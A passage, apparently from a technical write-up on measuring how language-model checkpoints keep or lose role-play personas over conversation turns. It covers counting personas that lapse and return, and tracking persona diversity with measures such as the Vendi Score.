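| 10 | 133 | 143 |
| 20 | 98 | 136 |
| 50 | 39 | 117 |

The first checkpoint has the wider range of personas in first replies, but the second has the wider range from the eighth turn on. Real models may not lose personas along such a smooth curve, so an experimenter has to measure the range at several turns.

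The experimenter also has to decide how to count personas that lapse and then return. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent called Paul whose persona was no longer in the system-level instructions but was still described in the conversation. The agent began to speak of Paul as somebody else, then resumed the role after the user contradicted it. A curve that tracks only personas that have never lapsed would exclude Paul from the time of the lapse, while a count of the personas active a few turns later would include him.

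A checkpoint probably doesn't lose personas at random. If it loses depressed patients and villains first and keeps accountants, the variety of its personas can fall faster than their number. The remaining personas may also have become more alike without any of them breaking character, so evaluators need to recompute a distinctness measure, such as the Vendi Score, at each point on the curve.
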